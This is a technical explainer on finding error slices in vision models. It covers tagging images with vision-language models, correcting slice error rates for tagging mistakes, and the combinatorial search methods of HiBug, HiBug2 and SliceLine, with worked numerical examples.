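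CLIP's accuracy depended on the attribute, even on portraits. CLIP tagged 7,393 of the 202,599 CelebA images as women wearing hats, but the dataset's labels give only 2,947. If those labels are correct, at least 60% of CLIP's tags for that combination were wrong. Gannamaneni and colleagues also found that CLIP could not reliably separate pale skin from other skin.

For the street scenes, they checked 60 pedestrians per value by hand to estimate the precision and recall of the tags. Precision is the share of images tagged with a value that have it, and recall is the share of images with that value that received the tag. The table shows some of their results for Cityscapes and BDD100k, a set of driving images that includes many night scenes.

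| Value | Cityscapes: precision | Cityscapes: recall | BDD100k: precision | BDD100k: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| female | 97% | 95% | 84% | 90% |
| young | 56% | 97% | 69% | 93% |
| dark skin | 55% | 71% | 82% | 92% |
| bright clothing | 85% | 23% | 81% | 30% |
| blurry | 63% | 87% | 71% | 42% |
| not blurry | 95% | 82% | 48% | 74% |

CLIP's gender tags remained accurate on street images, but its tags for other attributes failed in different ways. CLIP found nearly all the young pedestrians in Cityscapes but also tagged many adults as young. Its precision and recall for bright clothing imply that it tagged only about 11% of the pedestrians as brightly dressed, when about 40% were. In BDD100k, fewer than half of the pedestrians it tagged as not blurry were sharp.

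Gannamaneni and colleagues excluded the smallest pedestrians from these results, partly because neither CLIP nor a person could judge age or gender from so few pixels. The figures therefore overstate how well CLIP would tag a complete street scene. A newer model couldn't judge these pedestrians' age or gender either, because the images don't contain enough detail.

Current models still judge some attributes much less reliably than others. *NegT2IBench* (2026) uses vision-language models to judge whether pictures from image generators match statements about colour, material and spatial relations. The table gives its agreement scores for two recent models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, when they judged each statement separately. The differences between rows are more useful than the absolute scores, because an agreement score is not a plain accuracy.

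| Kind of statement | Qwen3-VL: positive | Qwen3-VL: negated | InternVL3.5: positive | InternVL3.5: negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 83.2 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Material | 69.7 | 67.8 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Depth | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| Direction | 61.7 | 53.2 | 59.0 | 49.0 |
| Comparison | 57.3 | 41.9 | 61.7 | 40.0 |
| Proximity | 53.2 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 50.1 |

These models can now handle negation in statements about colour or material, which is a large improvement on CLIP. Negation still lowers agreement on most relations, especially comparisons. Long descriptions are also difficult. When Qwen3-VL-32B gave one verdict on a whole prompt, its overall agreement was 48.6, compared with 63.3 for separate positive statements. The tasks differ, since one mistake can make the verdict on a whole prompt wrong, but the result favours splitting a long description into parts.

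The low scores for relations are a problem for sentence-based methods such as GH-ESD, whose main advantage is that they can express relations. A language model can easily propose "bicycle to the left of a parked car", but the tagger may not recognise it reliably. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* reports that "left" and "right" are harder for vision-language models than "on" and "under", and attributes this to the training captions. Caption writers tend to avoid "left" and "right", which depend on the point of view, and prefer phrases such as "next to".

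The same paper similarly found that models count small numbers of objects better than large ones, and that captions often use "several" or "a group of" instead of a large number. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, ranks counting among the harder tasks, colour among the easier ones, and size as harder than colour. The values "one person", "two people" and "more than two" are therefore better for tagging than exact numbers up to twenty.

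Material tags need particular care because their errors are hard to correct afterwards. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) tested vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller relative of GH-ESD's tagger, with questions of the form "Is the [object] [attribute]?" It examined whether false "yes" answers came from the model's expectations about words or from misleading evidence in the image. Expectations helped predict which colour words drew false answers, but their correlation with false answers about material was only 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a measure of the visual evidence. A calibration method reduced the errors for colour and states but not for material.

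Colour can also be hard to tag. The benchmarks mostly use named colours, such as red, whereas CLIP's worst recall on Cityscapes was for "bright" clothing. The choice of values probably explains part of that failure, since dark and bright have no exact boundary. The Cityscapes images are also rather grey.

### Tagging an image or one object in it

A tag such as "night" can describe a whole photograph, but "partly hidden" usually describes one object. If a street scene contains six pedestrians and one stands behind a van, tagging the whole image as "pedestrian partly hidden" puts all six in the slice. If a detector misses only the hidden one, the slice would appear to have a miss rate of one in six.

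*GH-ESD* avoids this by tagging regions. A region can be an object that the model under test detected correctly, an object it missed, a place where it detected an object that wasn't there, or an area where its outline was wrong. The coordinates come from the dataset's labels for a missed object and from the model's output for a false detection. The region can also be the whole image when the description concerns something like lighting.

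The Apple team compared the two approaches using the fixed hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects". Precision at 10 was 0.80 with object-level tagging, meaning that eight of the ten highest-ranked items belonged to the expert-defined slice, and 0.60 with image-level tagging. Both used the same language model and tagger, so the change of region probably caused the difference. But a difference of two items in ten on a single hypothesis is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

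A developer can direct the tagger to an object by cropping the image or by giving coordinates. Gannamaneni and colleagues cropped each pedestrian and padded the crop to a square so that CLIP's preprocessing would not change the person's proportions. Cropping suits CLIP, which can't follow an instruction to look at one region. But it also removes the surroundings, so a tight crop of a face in a mirror may look like an ordinary face. GH-ESD gives the tagger the whole image and puts the coordinates of a box or point in the prompt. This keeps the mirror visible, but the tagger has to find the right place.

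The tagger may also identify a colour correctly but assign it to the wrong object. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a benchmark for this mistake, using images with several objects of the same kind. Its questions include "What color is the leftmost car?" and "Is the middle car red?" A developer could test a tagger with similar questions before using it on crowded scenes.

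According to *GH-ESD*, HiBug2 can tag individual objects but still computes errors for the whole image. This limits the usefulness of the object tags. In the street scene, HiBug2 might tag the hidden pedestrian correctly and still average the detector's error on that pedestrian with its errors on the five people it found.

### Time and computing cost

Tagging takes over 95% of HiBug2's running time. Chen and colleagues report about 6 seconds per query, so tagging 10,000 images one at a time would take nearly 17 hours. Running 50 threads in parallel would ideally cut this to 20 minutes, but they report about 30 in practice. They only need to tag each dataset once. After retraining the model under test, they can reuse the tags and update the list of error slices in a few seconds.

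In HiBug, the computation needed for matching grows in proportion to the number of attributes. When descriptions are tested one at a time, the amount of computation depends heavily on the tagger. The Apple team compared three taggers on the NICO++ photographs: SigLIP, a matching model similar to CLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o, which can answer questions.

| Tagger | Time per 1,000 images | Precision at 10 |
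|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.1 seconds, with embeddings already computed | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10 seconds on one A100 graphics processor | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes, with ten requests at a time | 0.71 |

The gap between SigLIP and the other two is much larger than the two-point spread among the language models that proposed the hypotheses, so a developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on the tagger.

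If these times are for one description, testing 100 descriptions on 10,000 images would take SigLIP under two minutes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B nearly three hours and GPT-4o about three and a half days. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is fast partly because it answers in a single word and because every prompt about an image begins with the same instructions and picture, which the software processes once and reuses for each new description. These models are no longer new, so the times are only a rough guide for developers today.

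Some attributes don't need a tagger. Gannamaneni and colleagues took occlusion from BDD100k's existing labels and used each pedestrian's bounding box to calculate their size. Both methods take less compute than asking a vision-language model and are probably more accurate.

### Checking the tagger by hand

General benchmarks can't show how well a tagger works on a particular dataset, so a developer should check a sample by hand. Gannamaneni and colleagues used a procedure that needs 60 randomly chosen images for each value.

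Suppose a tagger sorts 10,000 photographs of cyclists by whether the head is partly hidden, tagging 1,000 "yes" and 9,000 "no". The developer checks a sample of 60 from each group and finds that 48 of the "yes" tags and 57 of the "no" tags are correct. Precision is therefore about 80% for "yes" and 95% for "no".

To see how far a sample of 60 can be trusted, let *q* be the true precision and suppose that all values of *q* are equally likely beforehand. After finding *l* correct tags among *n*, the probability of each possible *q* is proportional to

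*q^l · (1 − q)^(n − l)*.

The mean of this distribution is *(l + 1) / (n + 2)*. For *l* = 48 and *n* = 60, the mean is 79% and the standard deviation is five percentage points. A sample of this size is therefore enough to distinguish a good tag from a useless one, but not a precision of 80% from one of 85%.

Recall requires both samples, because the partly hidden heads that the tagger missed are among the images tagged "no". If *P* images have the tag "yes" and *N* have the tag "no", with precisions *q_P* and *q_N*, then

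*recall = P · q_P / (P · q_P + N · (1 − q_N))*.

In the example, the tagger found about 800 partly hidden heads and missed about 450, so recall is 800 / 1,250, or 64%. This estimate is much less certain than the one for precision, because each mistake in the "no" sample represents 150 photographs. One mistake instead of three would have raised the estimate to 84%, and six would have lowered it to 47%. Gannamaneni and colleagues report the same margin of error for recall as for precision in every row of their results, which looks like an error, because the margin for recall should usually be wider when a value is rare.

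The developer can narrow it by checking more of the "no" images. Graded scores help because an image that scored 0.45 is more likely to be a missed case than one that scored 0.02. The developer can divide the "no" images into bands by score, check more images in the higher bands, and weight each band's result by its size. The same check shows whether 0.5 is a sensible threshold. The Apple team uses 0.5 as the default but notes that the right threshold varies between taggers.

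The person checking the tags should not see the tagger's answer, which could influence their own. It also helps to have two people label the same images independently. If they often disagree about whether clothing is "bright", the value is too vague, and changing the tagger won't help.

Checking every value quickly becomes a lot of work. HiBug2's list for pose estimation has 46 attributes, and with three values each, 60 checks per value would come to 8,280 checks. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked only single values and estimated the precision of combinations by multiplying the results, which assumes that the tagger's mistakes on different attributes are unrelated. Another shortcut is to check only the values that appear in the worst slices. This would catch false alarms but could miss a real error slice that bad tagging had hidden, so it is worth also checking a few values that a developer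 has other reasons to worry about.

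## How tagging mistakes distort a slice's measured error

A search over tagged images measures the observed slice error, which is the error rate among images tagged with a value. The developer wants the true slice error, which is the error rate among images that really have the value. The two can differ widely even when most of the tags in a dataset are right.

Suppose a model that checks photographs of cyclists for helmets tends to mistake hoods for helmets. It errs on 40% of hooded cyclists and on 10% of everyone else. The test set has 10,000 photographs, and 500 of them (5%) show a hood. The tagger finds 80% of the hoods, but it also tags 10% of the other cyclists as hooded, perhaps because of long hair or a raised collar. (The numbers are invented.)

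| Photographs | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood, tagged "hood" | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| No hood, tagged "hood" | 950 | 95 | 10% |
| **All tagged "hood"** | **1,350** | **255** | **19%** |
| Hood, not tagged | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| No hood, not tagged | 8,550 | 855 | 10% |
| **All not tagged** | **8,650** | **895** | **10%** |

Only 400 of the 1,350 tagged photographs show a hood, so the tag's precision is about 30%. The other 950 lower the slice's measured error rate from 40% to 19%. The model's overall error rate is 11.5%, so the developer sees a gap of about 7 percentage points when the real gap is almost 29.

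### Why rare values suffer most

The same tagger distorts the measured error much less when hoods are common. If half the cyclists wear one, the tagger correctly tags 4,000 of the 5,000 cyclists with hoods and wrongly tags 500 of the 5,000 without. Precision is then 89%, and the observed error is 37%, close to the true 40%. The next table varies only the share of cyclists with hoods.

| Share with a hood | Precision of the tag | Observed slice error | Overall error |
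|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 37% | 25% |
| 20% | 67% | 30% | 16% |
| 5% | 30% | 19% | 11.5% |
| 1% | 7% | 12% | 10.3% |

When a value is rare, the images without it far outnumber those with it, so even a small rate of false tags can fill most of the slice with images that lack the value. At 1%, the slice looks almost the same as the rest of the dataset.

### When a few wrong tags are harmless

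Chen and colleagues did not test their claim about HiBug2 that a few wrong tags rarely change a slice's average. In the hood example, the observed error is lower than the true error by the share of wrong tags in the slice times the gap in error rate between the two kinds of image. If 5% of the tags in the slice are wrong and the gap is 30 points, the observed error is only 1.5 points too low, and the claim holds.

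But the wrong tags must be few compared with the slice, not with the dataset. The tagger in the example is right about hoods in 8,950 of the 10,000 photographs, yet 70% of its "hood" tags are wrong. To reach 90% precision while still finding 400 hoods, it could wrongly tag at most 44 of the 9,500 other cyclists, or about one in 200. If half the cyclists wore hoods and it found the same share of them, it could wrongly tag nearly one in eleven of the others.

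If hoods appear in 5% of the images, the hood tag would need a precision of about 72% for its slice to meet HiBug2's 20-point margin. HiBug2 also combines three attributes at a time, which makes the margin harder to meet. If each of three tags has a precision of 90% and their mistakes are unrelated, only 73% of the images in the combined slice have all three values.

Missed images are less of a problem in this example. The 100 hoods the tagger misses have the same error rate as the 400 it finds, so leaving them out makes the slice smaller but doesn't bias its error rate. A small slice may still fall below HiBug2's minimum of ten images.

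### Recovering the true error

Gannamaneni and colleagues derived a formula that undoes the dilution. Let *S* be the images that really have the value and *C* the images tagged with it. Let *p* now stand for the share of tagged images that have the value, and *q* for the share of untagged images that lack it. If the tagger's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, each observed error rate is a weighted average of the same two true rates:

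*e(C) = p · e(S) + (1 − p) · e(not S)*

*e(not C) = (1 − q) · e(S) + q · e(not S)*.

These are two equations with two unknowns. Multiplying the upper one by *q* and the lower one by *(1 − p)*, then subtracting, removes *e(not S)* and leaves

*e(S) = [e(C) · q + e(not C) · (p − 1)] / (p + q − 1)*.

In the example, *p* is 0.2963 and *q* is 0.9884. The observed error rates are 0.1889 for tagged photographs and 0.1035 for untagged ones, so

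*e(S) = (0.1889 × 0.9884 − 0.1035 × 0.7037) / 0.2847 = 0.40*,

which is the true rate. With hoods on half the cyclists, the formula also gives 40%.

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one shows that the observed gap between tagged and untagged images is the true gap multiplied by the denominator, *p + q − 1*. In the example, the denominator is 0.2847, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 8.5 points, and dividing by 0.2847 restores it.

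The developer needs to know only how often the tags are wrong, not which ones, and can estimate that rate by checking 60 images per value by hand.

Tags for two yes-or-no attributes sort the images into four groups, and because some tags are wrong, each group's observed error rate is a mixture of the four true error rates. Gannamaneni and colleagues calculate the shares in each mixture by multiplying the tags' precisions for the individual attribute values, then solve the resulting four equations together for the true rates.

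### When the tagger and the model fail on the same images

So far, we have assumed that the model has the same error rate on hooded cyclists whether or not the tagger recognised the hood. Under that assumption, wrong tags can make a real difference in error rate look smaller, but they can create a false one only by chance. The assumption often fails because a dark or blurred photograph is hard for both the tagger and the model. Gannamaneni and colleagues found in their experiments that the tagger's mistakes were not always independent of the model's.

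Tagging mistakes can create a false slice when they occur more often on images the model finds difficult. Suppose another helmet model errs on 10% of cyclists, whether or not they wear hoods. Most of the 950 cyclists wrongly tagged "hood" are in dark photographs, where this model errs more often, so it errs on 285 of the 950 (30%). It also errs on 40 of the 400 correctly tagged cyclists, which brings the tagged group's observed error to 24%, against 10% overall. The developer would wrongly attribute the extra errors to hoods instead of darkness.

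The correction formula makes this worse because it assigns the high error among tagged images to the minority that really show hoods. It returns an estimated error of 64% for a slice whose true error is 10%.

Tagging mistakes can also hide a real slice. In the earlier example, the model errs on 40% of hooded cyclists. Suppose the tagger finds the 400 hoods photographed in daylight, where the model errs 30% of the time, but misses the 100 photographed at night, where it errs 80% of the time. The observed error then falls to 16%, only about 4 points above the overall rate. The formula raises it to 29%, still well below 40%.

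### The terms for dependent mistakes

Gannamaneni and colleagues also give an exact version of the formula, which adds two terms for dependence:

*e(S) = [e(C) · q + e(not C) · (p − 1)] / (p + q − 1) + δ_S · [pq / (p + q − 1) − r] + δ_N · [(p − 1) · q / (p + q − 1)]*.

Here *r* is the tag's recall, and each *δ* is the model's error rate on wrongly tagged images minus its error rate on correctly tagged ones. *δ_S* covers images that have the value, where a wrong tag means a hood was missed. *δ_N* covers images that lack it, where a wrong tag means a hood was tagged but isn't there. The extra terms vanish when both *δ_S* and *δ_N* are zero.

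The multipliers depend only on the tagger, so a developer can calculate them without knowing either *δ*. In the example, they are 0.23 for *δ_S* and −2.44 for *δ_N*. If the model's error rate is ten points higher on cyclists wrongly tagged as hooded than on other bareheaded or capped cyclists, the simple formula overestimates the true slice error by 24 points. A large multiplier therefore means the simple formula could be badly wrong, even if nobody has measured the dependence.

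Measuring the two *δ* values requires hand labels for enough images of each kind, including the mistakes. Only one in 87 of the untagged photographs in the example shows a hood, so the developer would have to check over 4,000 of them to find 50 missed hoods, which would give only a rough error rate. The work multiplies with every combination of values. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider this too much effort and leave both terms out of their search.

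For one suspicious slice, a developer can avoid the tagger altogether. The steps are to take a sample of the photographs the model got wrong and another of those it got right, and check both by hand for hoods. Let *u* be the share with hoods among the errors, *v* the share among the correct answers and *E* the overall error rate. Then

*e(S) = u · E / [u · E + v · (1 − E)]*.

In the original example, *u* is 17.4%, *v* is 3.4% and *E* is 11.5%, which again gives 40%. With 300 photographs in each sample, the standard error is about eight points. The method takes 600 checks for a single value, so it suits a final check better than a search, but it doesn't require the tagger's mistakes to be independent of the model's.

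### A search in three stages

Gannamaneni and colleagues built the simple correction into an algorithm called the Systematic Weakness Detector. It uses SliceLine, an existing program that scores slices of tabular data by error rate and size.

1. SliceLine ranks the slices by their observed errors.
2. SliceLine ranks them again by their corrected errors, and the algorithm discards any slice for which *p + q − 1* is close to zero.
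3. The algorithm merges the two lists, removes duplicates and invalid slices, and sorts the rest by score.

They first tested the algorithm on an artificial table with 200,000 rows and nine yes-or-no attributes. Four of the attributes were present in about 5% of rows, and the other five in about half. They raised the error rate for chosen values by 1 to 30 points, then made a noisy copy of every column to simulate a tagger's output. They ran the test 100 times at each of three levels of tag quality. Single values and pairs of values gave 162 possible slices, about 30 of which counted as weak.

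With good tags (precision above 80%), all three stages found almost the same slices that SliceLine found with perfect tags. With medium and poor tags, the observed errors understated the differences between slices, while the corrected errors were close to the truth or overstated them. In these cases, the merged list recovered many more of the weak slices than the search on observed errors, and slightly more than the search on corrected errors alone, but it also included somewhat more false findings.

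This test favours the correction in two ways. First, the artificial tagging mistakes were random, so the independence assumption was true by design. Second, in the poorest setting, Gannamaneni and colleagues drew precision between 10% and 40% for the value and between 30% and 60% for its absence, so *p + q* could not exceed 1. When the sum is below 1, tags are worse than random, and images tagged "hood" contain a smaller share of hoods than untagged ones. The formula can correct for such tags if it has good estimates of *p* and *q*. But a real tagger is more likely to be uninformative than consistently backwards, and no formula can correct for uninformative tags.

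### Hats and pale skin in CelebA

For a harder test on real photographs, Gannamaneni and colleagues took an image classifier trained on a large version of ImageNet and ran it on all the CelebA portraits. They counted any answer other than "person" as an error, and the classifier was right 94.4% of the time. Many of its wrong answers were "pompadour" (a hairstyle) or "artifact" (probably because it focused on a hat). CLIP tagged the portraits for nine attributes, and CelebA's own labels served as the ground truth.

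The table gives the merged list's top seven slices, all of which involve hats.

| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no eyeglasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| Hat, no goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| Hat, not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

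The observed error was too low in every row, by 16 points on average. The corrected error was off by about 10 points on average and too high in six of the seven rows. For people in hats who weren't smiling, the correction made the estimate worse. Dependent mistakes could explain the overshoot, but the rows aren't independent evidence of that. They all use the "hat" tag, so one poor estimate of its precision would affect every row.

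Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it. This is reasonable when deciding what to investigate, but a developer who treats the corrected figure as a measurement could spend money collecting photographs for a weakness that is smaller than it appears.

The correction made less difference to the top of the ranking. The merged list's top seven slices included the six worst found with the true labels, but the search on observed errors had already ranked the same seven second to eighth. That search's top slice was "wearing hat, pale skin", a false finding based on CLIP's unreliable tags for pale skin. The quality check removed this slice as invalid.

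If the "pale skin" tags had been random, the slice should not have ranked first. It would have been an ordinary sample of the people tagged with hats, with about the same error rate as the whole group but a lower score because it was smaller. CLIP was probably responding to something else in the photographs that correlated with the classifier's errors or with real hats. If so, the quality check removed a slice created by related mistakes, although it measures only the precision of the tags. The classifier may still do unusually badly on pale people, but these tags can't be used to determine whether it does.

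The correction found more weak slices further down the ranking. Among the top 60 slices, the merged list included every weak slice found with the true labels, again with some false findings.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The formula fails when *p + q* equals 1. The tagged and untagged groups then contain the same share of images with the value, so comparing the groups gives no information about the value. When *p + q* is close to 1, the formula still gives an answer but divides by a small number, which magnifies inaccuracies in the inputs.

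Even in the hood example, the corrected slice error is fairly sensitive to the precision estimate. A hand check of 60 tagged photographs would estimate the 30% precision with a standard error of about six points. The corrected error would be 48% if the estimate were six points too low and 35% if it were six points too high.

Some of the results on street scenes are much less reliable. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested a pedestrian detector on the BDD100k driving images, and all five of its worst slices included the tag "not blurry". It would be surprising if a detector had more trouble with sharp pedestrians than blurred ones. The tag had a precision of only 48%, and "blurry" had 71%, so *p + q − 1* was 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.09. The corrected error for "not blurry" was 12.6%, compared with 5.7% overall. These figures imply an observed error of only about 7%, so most of the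 apparent weakness comes from the correction.

The slice passed the quality check, even though dependence could explain all of its excess error. The multiplier for *δ_N* is −1.9 here, so the excess would disappear if the detector's error rate were just four points higher on blurred pedestrians wrongly tagged as sharp than on those rightly tagged as blurred.

The correction is even more fragile for combinations of two attributes, because the formula divides by the product of their factors. On RailSem19, a set of images taken from trains and trams, the factors were 0.39 for "young" and 0.45 for "dark skin", giving a product of 0.18. Gannamaneni and colleagues report a corrected error of 100% for young pedestrians with dark skin and list it as 46 points above the overall rate. Their other RailSem19 results imply an overall rate of 64%, so the formula probably returned about 110% and the software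 capped it at 100%. An error rate above 100% is impossible, so a developer should treat one as a sign that the precision estimates are too rough or the assumptions are wrong.

Improving the tags is usually safer than relying on a large correction. In *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023) compared each image with several differently worded texts for each value, converted each set of similarities to percentages and averaged the percentages. For almost every attribute in CelebA, this gave better tags than using a single text. Better tagging raises *p* and *q*, which reduces the dilution and the size of the correction.

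*GH-ESD*, a paper from Apple, rejects this kind of correction because the correction needs a fixed set of tags, while the paper's method keeps generating new descriptions. The method instead tests whether errors become more common as the graded score rises. This avoids estimating *p* and *q*, but dependent mistakes can distort the result here too. If darker photographs get higher scores for "hood" and the model errs more often in the dark, errors will rise with the score even when hoods have no effect.

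## Searching combinations of attribute values

Even with perfect tags, a search that tests one value at a time can miss a failure that depends on several values together. For example, the small network (ResNet18) that Chen and colleagues trained on five kinds of bear confused white teddy bears with polar bears, and HiBug2 linked the mistake to toys that were white and held nothing. Konforti and colleagues also found error slices in which the model had recognised every concept correctly, but the combination of concepts was rare.

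The difficulty is the number of combinations. If there are *n* attributes with *m* values each, the number of slices that combine *k* values is

*C(n, k) · m^k*,

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* attributes from *n*. Chen and colleagues timed HiBug2's search on lists of up to 72 attributes. With three values per attribute, a list of that length gives these totals:

| Values combined | Sets of attributes | Possible slices |
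|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 216 |
| 2 | 2,556 | 23,004 |
| 3 | 59,640 | 1,610,280 |
| 4 | 1,028,790 | 83,331,990 |

### HiBug: grouping images by all their values

HiBug avoids this growth by combining all the attributes at once. It makes one pass through the images, groups those that match on every attribute, and counts the images and correct answers in each group. Each image belongs to exactly one group, so there are never more groups than images. Chen and colleagues report that this took 1.06 seconds for 4,536 combinations and 20,000 images.

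The drawback is that the groups are tiny. If all 4,536 combinations occurred, they would average 4.4 images each, so an accuracy of 60% could mean three correct answers out of five.

The table below uses invented data on 20 photographs of teddy bears, with only three attributes, to illustrate the problem. The model gets six of the photographs wrong, an error rate of 30%.

| Colour | Holding | Background | Photographs | Errors |
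|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | nothing | grass | 3 | 3 |
| white | nothing | indoors | 2 | 1 |
| white | an item | indoors | 3 | 0 |
| white | an item | grass | 1 | 0 |
| white | an item | snow | 1 | 0 |
| brown | nothing | grass | 3 | 0 |
| brown | nothing | indoors | 1 | 0 |
| brown | nothing | snow | 1 | 0 |
| brown | an item | indoors | 4 | 2 |
| brown | an item | grass | 1 | 0 |

Each row is one of HiBug's groups, and half of the rows contain a single photograph. The model is wrong about four of the five white bears that hold nothing, but the grouping splits those five by background. HiBug also tests single values, but the error rate is an unremarkable 40% both for white bears and for bears that hold nothing. The pattern is clear only in a combination of two attributes, which HiBug doesn't try.

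Each additional attribute splits the groups further. If photographs were grouped by all 46 attributes that HiBug2 lists for pose estimation, nearly every photograph would be in its own group.

### HiBug2: searching in layers

HiBug2 starts with single values, then moves on to pairs and triples. A slice is the parent of any slice that adds one more value to it, so "white" and "holding nothing" are both parents of "white, holding nothing". Adding a value can only remove images, so a slice is never larger than its parents. If a slice has fewer than ten images, all its descendants do too, and the search can skip them.

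The error rate allows no such shortcut, because adding a value can raise or lower it. A search that gave up on "white" because its error rate looked ordinary would miss the white bears that hold nothing. HiBug2 therefore considers only size during the search and leaves the errors until the end:

1. Count the images with each single value, and drop any value with fewer than ten.
2. Take two surviving slices that differ in only one attribute, such as "white, holding nothing" and "white, on grass", and combine them into a candidate for the next layer.
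3. Drop candidates with fewer than ten images, and repeat the matching until the slices have the desired number of values.
4. Compute the model's performance on every remaining slice, and remove slices that do better than their parents.

For the 20 teddy bears, let the minimum size be three. The attributes have seven values between them, and only snow, with two photographs, is too rare. Dropping it also eliminates four pairs and four triples that the search never has to count. The other six values form 12 pairs, of which only "holding an item, on grass" is too small. A triple can be large enough only if all three of its pairs are, which rules out the two triples that contain this pair. Six triples remain to be counted, and four of them have at least three photographs. In all, the search needs to count 25 of the 35 possible slices. (HiBug2 matches only two parents at a time, so it might count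 the two excluded triples before dropping them.)

The last step removes slices such as "white, indoors", whose error rate of 20% is lower than the 40% for all white bears. Five of the remaining slices meet HiBug2's margin of 20 percentage points, which here means an error rate of at least 50%.

| Slice | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| white, nothing, grass | 3 | 3 | 100% |
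| white, nothing | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| white, grass | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| nothing, grass | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| brown, item, indoors | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The search finds the combination that HiBug missed, but its size rule can make it miss others. A white teddy bear may look most like a polar bear when it is in snow, and the search never examines that combination. The same can happen in real data. Chen and colleagues had 850 validation images of each kind of bear. If three unrelated values each occur in a fifth of those images, only about seven images have all three, so HiBug2 would drop the slice.

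*FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a similar layered search for models that generate images. The search starts with an object and adds one attribute per layer. The model under test generates a batch of images for each combination, for example 25, so no combination is too rare to test. But the method has 437 attributes, so testing every pair for one object could take up to 2.4 million images.

### How much faster the layered search is

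Chen and colleagues report that HiBug2's search was about 115 times as fast as brute force for combinations of three attributes and 510 times as fast for four. They also timed a simpler layered search, which looks for a slice's images only among its parent's images but doesn't drop small slices. It took 12 times as long as HiBug2's search for three attributes and 7 times as long for four. Layering alone therefore made the search about 10 times as fast as brute force for three attributes and 73 times as fast for four.

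The brute-force baseline was also weak, because it searched the data separately for every slice. With HiBug's way of counting, one pass could cover all 27 slices for three attributes with three values each. Tagging takes so much longer than searching that a faster search would hardly change the total time.

### SliceLine: trading error against size

HiBug2 ranks its slices by performance alone, which favours small slices because a few images can easily have an extreme error rate. SliceLine, the program that Gannamaneni and colleagues ran on CLIP's tags, also takes size into account. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, define a slice's score as

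*score(S) = α · (e(S) / e(D) − 1) − (1 − α) · (|D| / |S| − 1)*.

Here *|D|* is the number of images in the dataset, *|S|* is the number in the slice, and *α* is a weight of at most 1. The first part rewards a high error rate relative to the overall rate, and the second penalises small slices. The whole dataset scores zero, and SliceLine reports only slices that score above zero.

The table gives the scores of the five teddy bear slices for two values of *α*.

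| Slice | Error rate | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| white, nothing, grass | 100% | 1.93 | 0.33 |
| white, nothing | 80% | 1.43 | 0.50 |
| white, grass | 75% | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| nothing, grass | 50% | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| brown, item, indoors | 50% | 0.43 | −0.50 |

At 0.95, the setting Gannamaneni and colleagues used, the score gives the same order as error rate but breaks the tie. At 0.75, "white, nothing" moves to the top. This is arguably the better description, since it covers one more error and leaves out the grass.

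In a larger dataset, a slice's size strongly affects its score even at 0.95. Suppose a model errs on 10% of 10,000 images. A slice of ten images, all wrong, scores −41, while a slice of 500 images with a 40% error rate scores 1.9. Ranking by error rate alone would put the ten images first, although the larger slice contains 200 errors.

The penalty can also hide serious weaknesses. At 0.95, a slice with 5% of the images must have more than twice the overall error rate to score above zero, and a slice with 1% must have more than 6.2 times the overall rate. If the model errs on 20% of images overall, no slice with 1% of the images or fewer can score above zero, because it would need an error rate above 100%.

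Lower weights are much stricter. At 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as balancing the two parts, no slice smaller than the dataset can score above zero, because it would need to contain more errors than the dataset does. SliceLine's *Slicefinder*, a Python version of the program, has a default weight of 0.6, at which a slice needs more than two-thirds of all the model's errors to score above zero. A developer looking for narrow weaknesses should raise this default.

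The score also lets SliceLine use errors to shorten the search. Adding a value to a slice can raise its error rate but not its number of errors. The brown bears account for two errors, so with a minimum size of three, no slice of brown bears can do worse than two errors in three photographs, which would score 0.88 at a weight of 0.95. If the developer wants only the top two slices, and the search has already found pairs that score 1.43 and 1.23, SliceLine can skip every triple that includes "brown". HiBug2 doesn't use this shortcut because its search doesn't depend on any model's errors, but developers can therefore reuse the search for every model they test on the same images.

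### One failure, many slices

Both programs search less efficiently when attributes are correlated. Combining two values that select the same images doesn't shrink the slice, so the size rule doesn't end that branch of the search. On two tables with correlated columns, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop after three or four layers.

A search can repeat a finding even when no two attributes duplicate each other. In the teddy bear example, every error in the first four slices involves a white bear that holds nothing. Gannamaneni and colleagues combined only two attributes at a time, and their top seven slices were still all variations on people in hats.

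HiBug2's lists are much longer. The table shows how many error slices Chen and colleagues report for combinations of three attributes. The pose models are four sizes of RTMPose.

| Task | Validation images | Error slices |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 4,250 | ResNet18: 1,086; CLIP: 499; BLIP: 384 |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 2,481 | YOLOv8: 4,808; RTMDet-X: 2,918; ViTDet-L: 2,258; CO-DINO: 2,014 |
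| Pose estimation | 7,057 | tiny: 11,357; small: 5,159; medium: 2,259; large: 2,053 |

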